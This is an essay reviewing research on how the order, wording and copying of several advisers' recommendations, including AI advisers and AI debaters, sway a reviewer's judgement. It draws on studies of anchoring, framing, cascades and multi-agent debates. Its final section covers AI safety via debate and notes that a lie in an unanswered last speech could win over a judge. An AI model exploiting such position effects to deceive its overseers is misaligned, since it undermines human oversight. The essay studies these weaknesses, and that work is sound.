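Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. Suppose a reviewer has no idea what a project will cost. She adopts the first adviser's estimate of 140, and then a second adviser, whom she considers equally good, estimates 90. Equal weighting would take her halfway, to 115. If she moves only 39% of the way, the average weight of advice in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, she ends at 120.5. If she receives the same estimates in the opposite order, she ends at 109.5.

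In general, if the estimates are A and B and the reviewer moves a share w of the way to the second, the two orders differ by:

(1 − 2w) × (A − B)

The gap here is 0.22 × 50 = 11. It disappears if she moves halfway to the later recommendation, and the later adviser has more influence if she moves further. The 39% comes from people adjusting their own estimates, and they may be more willing to abandon a number they took from an adviser a minute earlier. So the first adviser doesn't necessarily have more influence, even when people adjust too little.

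The main alternative explanation is selective recall, which psychologists usually call selective accessibility. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, or before or after the age of 140. Both numbers are obviously wrong, but the first group then guessed on average that he died at 50, and the second that he died at 67. Strack and Mussweiler propose that people briefly consider whether the anchor could be true, which brings to mind facts that fit it, and then use those facts in their own estimate. Adjustment could also explain these averages, because someone who adjusted upwards from 9 until the age seemed plausible would stop too low.

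The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict for a second adviser. With insufficient adjustment, the reviewer understands the second estimate but doesn't move far enough towards it, so more time and effort should help. With selective recall, she has already thought of projects that went over budget after seeing the first adviser's 140, so the second adviser's 90 looks naive to her. Thinking harder may only bring more overspent projects to mind. A second adviser who gave reasons for the lower figure should then influence her more than one who gave only the number, because the reasons would supply facts she hadn't thought of.

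Research on single anchors gives the recall explanation some support. Anchors have affected judgements about as much after a week as immediately, and people still show the effect when experimenters warn them about it. Asking people to consider why the anchor might be wrong has been the most reliable way to weaken it. But when people have a reason to be accurate, they adjust more from starting points they came up with themselves, so both recall and adjustment probably occur.

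A direct test of position keeps the anchor the same and moves it. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, did this with 289 people and eight general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Mississippi. Participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after some background information, and then made an estimate. The researchers measured anchoring like this:

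anchoring index = distance from the anchor to the estimate / distance from the anchor to the true value

A lower index means that the estimate stayed closer to the anchor. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background and 0.68 when it came after. The anchor therefore had more influence when it came first, even though participants had seen it less recently. In a separate experiment with 175 people, this difference was larger when participants had to keep six digits in mind rather than two.

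Both explanations can account for this. People who saw the anchor first may have looked for background facts that fitted it, while people who read the background first may already have formed an estimate to adjust from. The results need some caution because Wu and colleagues report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, but their own averages and spreads imply nearly 0.8, and they provide the preregistration only on request. The anchors were also not advice from an AI or anyone else, so to apply the result to the funder's file, we have to assume that the reviewer would read a second adviser's report in the light of the first adviser's number, as if it were the background information.

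### The same facts in different words

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have reproduced the effect many times.

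In equivalence framing, two descriptions refer to the same outcome. For example, an adviser could write that 80 of 100 similar projects succeeded or that 20 of them failed. If the reviewer approves a proposal after reading one sentence and rejects it after reading the other, at least one of her decisions was due to the wording rather than the proposal.

Some critics think the disease problem exaggerates how inconsistent people are. Its phrase "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, and it leaves out what happens to the other 400. Readers may also reasonably take the choice of words as a hint about the speaker's opinion. A colleague who mentions the 80 successes probably likes the proposal more than one who mentions the 20 failures.

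That hint may be less reliable when the writer is an AI, because the phrasing of the question can change the AI's wording and even its conclusion. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested language models as advisers on high-stakes decisions, giving them the same probabilities in neutral, gain and loss wording. Switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 cases, or 32%. The most common change, in 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In another 681, "yes" became "uncertain". Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare. Converting the probabilities to a standard form before the model answered reduced the rate of changes from about 34% to 7%.

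These results concern the models' answers, not people's reactions to them, but they suggest a problem for a reviewer with several advisers. If a staff member sends three advisers the same prompt, framed in terms of possible losses, the wording could make all three more cautious. The reviewer might then think that the advisers had independently found a problem with the proposal.

### Making one consideration central

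Emphasis framing means drawing attention to one consideration over others. The first adviser on the funder's proposal might write mainly about whether the budget is realistic, and the second mainly about how important the research could be. Because the two discuss different considerations, a reviewer can change her mind after reading the second without contradicting herself. She may have learned about something she had overlooked. But it would be a mistake to give the budget more weight only because she read about it first.

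An adviser can change a text's emphasis just by summarising it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the tone of news interviews and product reviews with the tone of AI summaries of them. Most of the models changed the tone, for instance from neutral to negative, in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. Summaries of product reviews tended to play down praise. The models included GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so today's rates may differ. A reviewer who reads such a summary before reading the proposal may form a first impression that the applicant's own text would not have given her.

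Few experiments have varied how AI advice is worded for human readers. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians received AI advice about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some received a recommended treatment, some a list of options to consider and some a list of options to avoid. Of the 158 physicians who left comments, 23 wrote that they would rather see what to do than what not to do. Six were confused or uncomfortable when the AI suggested several conflicting options, and five of these were in the group with options to consider. A reviewer with several AI advisers could face the same problem, although here all the suggestions came from one AI. The comments don't measure how much each format changed the physicians' treatment decisions.

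Kovach and colleagues say their experiment on guessing ages leaves open questions about wording. An AI could write that someone is "more likely" to be over 21, recommend an answer outright, give a probability or report a confidence interval. They also suggest varying the cut-off at which an AI turns a probability into a recommendation. If the funder's adviser recommends approval above 50%, it will write "approve" whether it calculates 51% or 95%. A reviewer who reads that recommendation first may begin with much more confidence than the calculation supports.

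### Competing frames over time

In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how opposing emphasis frames affect adults' and students' opinions on managing urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people received it. If advice works similarly, two advisers who repeat a weak argument about the budget won't necessarily outweigh a third with a strong argument about the science.

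In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman varied the time between opposing messages. The messages tended to cancel each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

People who evaluated the messages as they read them were an exception. In one experiment, some messages presented the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, as a defence against terrorism, and others presented it as a threat to civil liberties. The researchers asked some participants how each statement affected their support for the law, and asked others only how dynamic the statement's language was. Participants who had to consider their support formed an opinion as they read, and that opinion outweighed the opposing message that came later. Participants who rated the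 language had formed no such opinion, so when the researchers asked for their views, they had to rely on the arguments they could remember, which were mostly the recent ones.

This seems to contradict the belief-adjustment model, which predicts a recency effect when people judge after each item. The long delay may explain the difference. A person can remember for weeks that she favoured a law, even after forgetting why, and then treat that opinion as settled. If she hears the next argument in the same sitting, she still remembers her reasons and can see how the argument affects them.

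If the funder's reviewer reads all three recommendations in one afternoon, the nearest finding is that opposing frames roughly cancelled out. If the first arrives in March and the second in April, the second adviser's frame probably has the advantage, unless the reviewer made up her mind in March. All of this is inference from research on political messages. Chong and Druckman's participants were giving opinions on public issues, while a reviewer can reopen the March recommendation and has a professional reason to do so.

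### Assimilation and contrast

The first recommendation can also change how positive or negative the second one seems. People may judge something to be closer to its surroundings than it is, which is called assimilation, or further from them, which is called contrast. Suppose the second adviser gives the proposal 7 out of 10. The reviewer may think the two advisers largely agree if the first gave it a 6, but she may see the 7 as a serious reservation if the first gave it a 10.

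In 1992 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed that an earlier item's effect on a later judgment depends on how people categorise the earlier item. In one of their experiments, thinking about politicians involved in scandals made people trust politicians in general less, but other individual politicians more. People included the disgraced politicians in their picture of politicians as a group. When they judged another individual politician, they compared him with the disgraced ones, which made him seem more honest.

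If a reviewer takes the first adviser's 10 as information about the proposal, it becomes part of her picture of a strong application, and the later 7 seems to confirm this. If she takes the 10 as an example of how advisers score, the 7 looks low by contrast. Contrast is also more likely when the earlier item is extreme.

This makes an extreme first recommendation risky for the adviser who gives it. Suppose a reviewer is planning to give a grant of 100,000, and one adviser recommends 300,000 and the next 140,000. Anchoring would raise the amount she considers suitable, and contrast would make 140,000 look modest. Both effects would make her more likely to accept the second adviser's figure.

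Reading recommendations one at a time may make their differences seem larger than reading them side by side. In experiments on physical attractiveness, people rated an unattractive face higher when it appeared beside an attractive one and lower when it appeared after one. But rating faces is very different from weighing advice, and a reviewer can check what a score means by reading the reasons for it.

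### How much the reviewer investigates

A first recommendation can affect the decision even if the reviewer gives it the right weight, because it can change what she finds out next. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then decides how much more information to gather before acting. She knows how accurate the advice is, and getting it takes no time or effort. Further inquiry takes time or effort, and the amount rises with the uncertainty it removes. She chooses the inquiry that gives her the best result after accounting for that time or effort.

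Chen and colleagues judge the advice by the expected payoff of the final decision, before subtracting the cost of inquiry. An employer or a patient might use the same standard, since they often can't see the reviewer's effort.

Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the patient has a severe condition, for which treatment is worth 3, and a 30% chance that the patient is low-risk, for which it is worth 1. There is a 60% chance that the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful, for which it is worth −3. Not treating is always worth 0.

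Without advice, the doctor thinks some tests are worth running. Suppose an AI tells her, with perfect accuracy, whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats the patient. If it isn't, the chances become one-third low-risk and two-thirds harmful, and she decides against both further tests and treatment. The treatment rates below follow from the model's assumptions.

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI advice | Treated with AI advice |
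|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |
| low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

The AI helps the doctor find every severe case, but she no longer treats any of the low-risk patients who would have benefited. The average quality of her decisions falls by nearly 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300 (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0).

She stops testing because the AI has ruled out the severe condition, and the small benefit from treating a low-risk case isn't worth the effort of looking for it. Before the advice, a test might also have revealed a severe case, with a large benefit from treatment. Stopping saves her 0.244 in testing effort, so her result net of effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Whether the advice did harm depends on whether her effort counts. Chen and colleagues also construct a case, with a different formula for the effort of inquiry, in which the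 advice lowers her result both before and after subtracting effort.

Their general condition uses a function, G, that gives the expected quality of the final decision for each belief a person might hold when she begins her inquiry. Advice replaces her starting belief, μ, with one of several possible beliefs, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, which occur with probabilities α₁, α₂ and so on and average back to μ. The advice lowers the quality of her decisions when:

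α₁G(μ₁) + α₂G(μ₂) + … < G(μ)

Advice can't lower quality if G is convex, meaning that its average over any set of beliefs is at least as high as its value at their average. If G isn't convex, some advice will lower quality for some starting belief.

When there are only two possible states of the world, G is always convex. So if a proposal is either sound or unsound, accurate advice can't make a rational reviewer's decisions worse on average than having no advice. This result doesn't compare different orders of advice, so it can still matter which adviser she reads first.

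Real proposals are rarely just sound or unsound. Suppose the funder wants to support both outstanding projects and modest but useful ones, and to reject unworkable ones. If the first adviser reliably identifies outstanding projects, it could act like the AI in the medical example. When it doesn't flag a proposal as outstanding, the reviewer might reject the proposal without reading the other recommendations, which could have shown that it was modest but useful. This extension treats the later advisers as the costly inquiry. Chen and colleagues model only one adviser and let the person choose any kind of inquiry, whereas a reviewer can only read the recommendations she has.

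Advice can also redirect an inquiry without stopping it. In another of their examples, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine category. Without advice, she concentrates on telling the important categories apart. The AI's advice often makes the routine category look more likely, so she shifts some of her attention to it from the important ones. This lowers the quality of her decisions by only about 0.6%, so although the example shows that redirection can do harm, it doesn't establish that the harm is usually large.

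More informative advice doesn't always lead to better decisions. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice can do harm, uninformative advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Decisions get worse at first because the advice discourages further inquiry before it is good enough to replace that inquiry. Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. A reviewer may be less inclined to open the second report after a short, clear verdict from the first adviser than after a long, difficult one.

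These results are theoretical, and experiments so far give only indirect evidence about what people do. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made a diagnosis, heard an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They took 2.7 seconds on average when the AI agreed with them and 6.0 seconds when it disagreed. Thinking for less time after agreement can be reasonable, since agreement is some evidence that the first answer was right. A few seconds of thought also differs from ordering a test or reading a report.

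*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Raising the stakes did not clearly change this. Someone who no longer feels unsure has less reason to seek more evidence, although that is a different choice from withholding an answer.

Advice can also lead a reviewer to examine a case more closely. In the sepsis study, seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case, and five of the seven had received a single recommended treatment. One physician felt that someone was watching and judging the decision.

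Each of these experiments involved one AI adviser. If people react to a second adviser as they did to the first, a reviewer who has accepted the first recommendation will spend less time on a second that agrees with it than on one that disagrees. The extra time may not change her mind. In the age-guessing experiment by Scheunemann and colleagues, most people kept their estimate when a fourth adviser contradicted the first three.

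## How agreement builds up when later advisers follow earlier ones

Three matching opinions are strong evidence when each adviser examined the proposal alone. But if the second and third advisers read the first one's answer and went along with it, the reviewer may have only one independent opinion.

Copying between advisers can mislead a reviewer through correlation neglect, which means treating recommendations that share a source or copy each other as if they were independent. A reviewer who knew about the copying could discount the copies. Correlation neglect can also mislead her when no adviser has seen another's work, because AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

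### How a cascade starts

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of how sensible people can end up copying each other. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar model that year and called the result an informational cascade. The example below uses their reasoning.

Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and several advisers examine it one after another. Each adviser reaches a private finding, "sound" or "unsound", which is right 70% of the time, and the advisers' errors are independent. Advisers see the earlier recommendations but not the findings behind them. Each recommends whichever answer is more likely to be right, and tosses a coin if both are equally likely.

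The first adviser has only its own finding, so it follows it. Anyone who reads its recommendation can tell what it found.

The second adviser repeats the first recommendation if its own finding agrees with it. If its finding disagrees, the two findings cancel out and the adviser tosses a coin. A second approval is therefore weaker evidence than the first. For a sound proposal, the second adviser repeats an approval with probability 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85. For an unsound one, the probability is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65. The second approval multiplies the odds that the proposal is sound by 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, while the first multiplied them by 2.33.

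After two approvals, the odds are 2.33 × 1.31 ≈ 3.05, a probability of 75%. If the third adviser's own finding is "unsound", the odds fall to about 1.31, which is still a probability of 57%, so it approves whatever it finds. The fourth adviser therefore learns nothing from its recommendation and is in the same position as the third, so the cascade continues.

For a sound proposal, the chances after two advisers are:

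correct cascade (approve, approve) = 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%

wrong cascade (reject, reject) = 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%

no cascade yet = 21%

If the first two advisers disagree, their findings must have differed too, so the findings cancel out and the third adviser is in the same position as the first. Each new pair has the same 79% chance of starting a cascade, and fewer than one sequence in a hundred gets past six advisers without one. The chance that a sequence eventually reaches a wrong cascade is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%.

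When later advisers follow earlier ones, even a very long line of them is barely more reliable than a single adviser, which is wrong 30% of the time. If eleven advisers worked separately, their majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

The 25% figure depends heavily on the assumption that advisers break ties by flipping a coin. If they always trusted their own finding in a tie, the eventual chance of a wrong cascade would fall to about 16%. If they always deferred to the previous adviser, everyone would repeat the first recommendation, and the chance would rise to 30%.

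The model also assumes that advisers see only each other's verdicts. If the first two advisers showed their evidence, the third could add it to its own. AI advisers usually do give reasons, so a complete cascade is less likely for them. But an adviser that has already read an approval may write reasons that support it and leave out its own doubts.

### The same findings in a different writing order

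A cascade can rest on very little evidence, so one better adviser can break it. In the funder's file, two advisers are right 70% of the time and the third is right 80% of the time. Suppose the two weaker advisers privately find the proposal sound and the best one finds it unsound. If they know each other's accuracy and follow the rules above, the recommendations the reviewer receives depend on how the advisers worked.

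| How the advisers wrote | Recommendations, in the order written | Chance that the proposal is sound | Chance if the reviewer assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| separately | approve, approve, reject | 58% | 58% |
| in turn, best adviser last | approve, approve, reject | 43% | 58% |
| in turn, best adviser second | approve, reject, approve | 58% | 58% |
| in turn, best adviser first | reject, reject, reject | 20% | 4% |

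When the best adviser writes last, its finding against a proposal is strong enough to outweigh two earlier approvals. The recommendations look the same as if the advisers had worked separately, but the second adviser might have decided to approve by tossing a coin, so the proposal is probably unsound.

When the best adviser writes first, the other two suppress their own findings. The reviewer sees three rejections and can't tell that two advisers had found the proposal sound. Rereading the file in another order won't help her, because nobody wrote those findings down. They would be preserved if each adviser had to submit a recommendation before seeing the others.

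Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested cascades with people in 1997. One urn contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another contained one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants then took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each draw had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the correct urn.

Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some led participants to choose the wrong urn. So people sometimes set aside their own evidence and follow earlier guesses, much as the theory predicts. But Anderson and Holt's participants knew exactly how informative each draw was, while advisers who assess a research proposal rarely know how informative each other's evidence is. The participants were also in the position of the advisers, so the result doesn't show how a reviewer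 would interpret several matching guesses in a row.

### Counting copies as evidence

Suppose ten advisers, each right 70% of the time, all approve a proposal that had an even chance of being sound. If they are independent, the odds that it is sound are:

2.33¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

If eight of the ten simply copied the other two, only two approvals count:

2.33² ≈ 5.4 to 1

A reviewer who counts all ten would expect to approve an unsound proposal in about one in 4,800 such cases, but she would actually do so in about one in six or seven. In the cascade described above, where even the second approval may have come from a coin toss, she would do so in one in four.

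Copied recommendations can also make reading order matter more. In the belief-adjustment model, a fully sensitive reviewer who read two approvals and a rejection ended at 71% if the rejection came first and 33% if it came last, a gap of 38 points. With ten approvals of the same strength, she would end at over 99% if the rejection came first and 40% if it came last, a gap of 60 points, even though the eight extra approvals contain no information. A real reader would probably tire of the repetition and react less to each new copy. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because the copies would outweigh a lone rejection that the reviewer read first.

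Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people double-count in this way. Four computers each produced an independent estimate of an unknown number. All participants saw the first estimate, and one group also saw the other three. The other group instead saw reports from three intermediaries, each giving the average of the first estimate and one of the remaining ones. This group could calculate the hidden estimates. If the first estimate was 100 and an intermediary reported 120, the hidden estimate had to be 140.

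Averaging the four numbers on the screen would give the first estimate 62.5% of the weight, because it is also part of every intermediary's report. Someone who worked backwards to the four original estimates would give each a quarter of the weight.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for taking the reports at face value. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping reports, which means the first estimate got about half of the total weight. It was 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent estimates. In a version with higher stakes, where average earnings were nearly twice as high, the median for overlapping reports was similar, at 0.65.

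In a simpler version of the task, the median dropped to zero. Most participants could do the arithmetic, but many approached the problem wrongly once it became moderately complex. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that drawing their attention to the overlap and to the independent estimates behind it had a large effect.

A reviewer with three advisers, one of which openly cites another, may therefore cope fairly well. Ten advisers with unknown connections would be much harder to judge than anything in this experiment, because Enke and Zimmermann's participants knew exactly how each report was made. A reviewer seldom knows which AI advisers share training data or have read each other's answers.

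The reviewer's own opinion can overlap with the advice too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats her own judgement and an AI's as independent when they are not, and so takes agreement as corroboration. Because of the overlap, she learns less from the AI, and she also counts the shared information twice. The paper cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists didn't allow for the overlap between their own information and an AI's predictions. If the same well-written summary impresses the funder's reviewer and all three advisers, she may feel that four judges have reached the same view independently.

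### Language models that answer in turn

Advisers in the cascade model calculate odds, but language models may follow earlier answers for quite different reasons, so their behavior when answering in turn needs to be checked directly. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates between AI models with no human reviewer. Each debate had three participants, one instance of a stronger model and two of a weaker one. They answered the same multiple-choice question one after another for four rounds, reading everything written so far, and the majority answer in the last round became the final one.

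Xu and colleagues built ten pairings from seven models, such as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash, and tested each pairing on the same 798 questions from four benchmarks. The stronger model in each pairing went either first or last. All seven are lighter models, much weaker than the strongest available in 2026.

Xu and colleagues first recorded each model's answer when it worked alone. They then measured the stronger model's influence using only the questions where the stronger and weaker models had disagreed and the debate had ended with one of their two answers. Influence is the percentage of these questions on which the debate ended with the stronger model's answer.

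| Benchmark | Influence, stronger model first | Influence, stronger model last | Accuracy, stronger model first | Accuracy, stronger model last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level disciplines) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
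| average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The stronger model had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark. Accuracy was higher in 30 of them, lower in eight and the same in two. The stronger model lost less influence by speaking last when it was much better than the weaker one.

The effect on accuracy is much smaller than on influence, partly because only about 45% of questions counted towards the influence figure. Moving the stronger model from last to first therefore changed the winning side on roughly 9% of all questions. On some of those questions the weaker model had been right, and on others both models were wrong.

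In one of the debates, the stronger model's correct answer never appeared. The question was how engineers choose the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. When asked alone, the model correctly answered that they go by the shaft's diameter. In the debate, it answered after two instances of the weaker model had given a wrong answer, and it adopted their answer at once. All three stayed wrong to the end, and someone who read only the transcript would have seen three models agree from the first round.

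However, the stronger model faced no earlier answers when it spoke first, but when it spoke last it faced two instances of the same weaker model, the second of which had already read the first one's answer. Xu and colleagues chose this design to keep the weaker side constant, and they never put the stronger model in the middle or used two different weaker models. The 21-point difference therefore combines the effects of speaking late and being outnumbered, which the experiment can't separate. The models also wrote different things in the two orders, so the difference isn't positional influence in the strict sense.

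In the debates, the group was 68.8% accurate when the stronger model went first and 66.4% accurate when it went last, compared with 62.3% for the stronger model alone. If the weaker models had only repeated the stronger one when it went first, the group's accuracy would have been about 62.3%. The weaker models probably contributed something useful, though the stronger model also had four chances to reconsider.

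Xu and colleagues then tried to reduce the disadvantage of speaking last by changing the models' instructions. When they told the stronger model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and resist changing its answer without strong evidence, its influence rose by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling it to be accommodating lowered its influence by 11.1 points and accuracy by 5.1 points, a bigger loss of accuracy than speaking last had caused.

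Giving the stronger model more influence did not always improve accuracy. When the stronger model was stubborn and the weaker ones were also accommodating, its influence rose further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. Instructions to be more or less outgoing had no consistent effect on influence and mainly changed answer length.

### Writing order and reading order can pull apart

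Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that later answers had more influence, apparently the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. But in Zhang and colleagues' debates, every model first answered independently, then read a list of all the answers and revised its own. Zhang and colleagues changed only the order of the list, sometimes putting the correct answers first and sometimes last.

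Putting the correct answers last worked best. With ten participants and one round of debate, this order improved accuracy on both logic and geometry puzzles by 22.8% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and by 3.2% to 4.0% for GPT-4o mini. Using it in practice would require already knowing which answers are correct, so Zhang and colleagues tried putting the answer with the most agreement last. They reported smaller gains, such as 8.8% for Qwen2.5-3B on the logic puzzles and 2.0% for GPT-4o mini.

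This workaround depends on the models making errors independently. If several models tend to make the same mistake, the most common answer may be wrong, and moving it to the end would give that mistake extra weight.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of reading order by rearranging finished answers, and found a form of recency. Xu and colleagues instead studied writing order by changing who answered first, since an early answer can alter later ones. Both effects could occur in the same file. If the funder's advisers write in turn and the reviewer reads their recommendations in that order, the first adviser may have influenced the other two recommendations, while the third has the advantage of being read last. Reversing the order on her screen would change who has that advantage, but not the first adviser's influence on the others.

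None of this establishes how a human reviewer would react, because models did all the reading in both studies.

### People facing a panel of AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, introduced earlier, gave people advice from several AIs in sequence. Its 348 participants, all recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each judged 50 cases. The main comparison of one, three and five AIs included 260 of the participants. Besides predicting income and reoffending, some participants predicted whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

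The AIs couldn't follow each other, because each was a simple statistical model that made its prediction alone. GPT-4o only turned the predictions into short explanations. But the models weren't fully independent, because for each task they all came from one larger model trained on the same 500 cases.

Adding advisers improved accuracy only up to a point. Participants were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice. After advice, average accuracy in the income task was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no clear difference to accuracy in the reoffending task, and five AIs were not reliably better than one in any task. If the AIs had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Shared errors may be one reason the larger panel didn't help.

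The panel's split mattered more than its size. The table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer when their first answer differed from it.

| How the panel split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

If advisers are independent and equally accurate, only the difference in number between the two sides should matter. A 4–1 split should be as convincing as a 3–0 split, because the dissenter cancels one member of the majority, and 3–2 should be as convincing as 2–1. In every task, though, people switched less often with the split in each pair that had more dissent. They seem to have responded to unanimity itself as well as to the size of the lead. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is between different groups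 of about 30 people each and Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test it.

In the five-AI panels, one dissenting AI clearly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. Switching also fell in the income task, from 88% to 74%, but this drop was not statistically clear. When the panel split 3–2, advice no longer improved accuracy in any task, and some participants wrote that disagreement confused them.

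Wrong panels did more harm when they were unanimous. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong majority kept it 60% of the time when one of the three AIs dissented, but only 21% of the time when all three agreed. The figures were 75% and 42% for reoffending, and 65% and 32% for dating. Unanimity also made participants more likely to abandon wrong answers, so dissent reduces helpful persuasion as well as harmful persuasion.

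The comparison doesn't prove that the dissent caused the difference. The experimenters chose the number of AIs but didn't assign the level of agreement, which depended on the case. AIs may agree more often on easy cases, and in the income task participants were already more confident about the cases where the panel was unanimous. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same case and change one AI's answer at random.

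Psychologists distinguish between following a majority because it seems likely to be right and following it because standing alone is uncomfortable. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people gave an obviously wrong answer in about 37% of the trials in which everyone else in the room had given it, and many of them presumably knew it was wrong. AI advisers can't make a reviewer feel foolish in quite the same way, but some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants wrote that a majority of AIs made them feel they had to go along. Others described treating the panel as a vote or as a sign of what was probably true.

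The questionnaire gives limited support to either explanation. Only three of 18 comparisons showed that people who felt more pressure or thought the AIs were more intelligent followed the majority more often, and chance alone would produce about one. In the experiment's second part, 88 new participants saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features made no clear difference to the participants' accuracy or to how often they switched.

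Participants had to show that they had read each AI's explanation before moving on to the next, so the experiment could have revealed an order effect. But Tsuchiya and Baba don't report randomising the display order, and they didn't analyse the results by position. Their figures combine cases where the lone dissenter appeared first with those where it appeared later. A reviewer who reads the dissent first might avoid accepting the majority answer too quickly, or might have dismissed the dissent by the time she reaches the last of four matching answers.

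## First word and last word when AI advisers argue in turn

Advisers who argue in turn speak several times and can answer one another, whereas advisers in a cascade can see each other's answers but each give the reviewer only one recommendation. Suppose one of the funder's advisers argues for approving the proposal and another argues for rejecting it. The first speaker gives the reviewer her first account of the case. The next speaker can point out that this account relied on last year's budget, but nobody answers the final speech.

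In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debates of this kind as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems defend different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The proposal rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But nobody can refute a lie told in the last speech, so the speaking order could affect who wins.

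### Reply and position

Suppose each side speaks three times. In a sequential debate the sides alternate, so the second speaker can answer all three of its opponent's speeches and the first speaker only two. In a simultaneous debate both sides write each round at the same time, having read only the earlier rounds. Each side can answer two of its opponent's speeches, and both closing speeches go unanswered.

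The second speaker in a sequential debate can write a better speech because it has read more of its opponent's case. This is an advantage of reply. An advantage of position comes only from the order in which the reviewer reads the speeches, and it could help either side. If the reviewer gives early speeches more weight, the first speaker's advantage of position works against the second speaker's advantage of reply.

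It is often reasonable for a reviewer to be persuaded by a reply. If the first adviser did use the wrong budget, she should think less of its argument. She should be more careful with objections in the last speech, because the opponent has no chance to answer them. Suppose an opponent who gets the chance rebuts 90% of false objections and 20% of true ones. If it leaves an objection unanswered, the odds that the objection is true rise by a factor of 0.8/0.1, or 8. Silence after the last speech leaves the odds unchanged, since the opponent could not have replied. In this example, a reviewer who treats both kinds of silence alike overestimates the odds for a last-speech objection by a factor of 8.

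The advantage of position is easier to isolate in simultaneous debates than in sequential ones. In a simultaneous debate, the experimenter can swap the two speeches within each round, and any change in the verdict is then positional influence in the strict sense. Rearranging a finished sequential debate would put some replies before the claims they answer. Running a new debate with the other side opening doesn't isolate the advantage, because both sides will then write different speeches.

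### Detective stories with the true side first or second

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and choose the guilty suspect. One side accused the real culprit, while the other accused the innocent character whom readers on a mystery website had found most suspicious.

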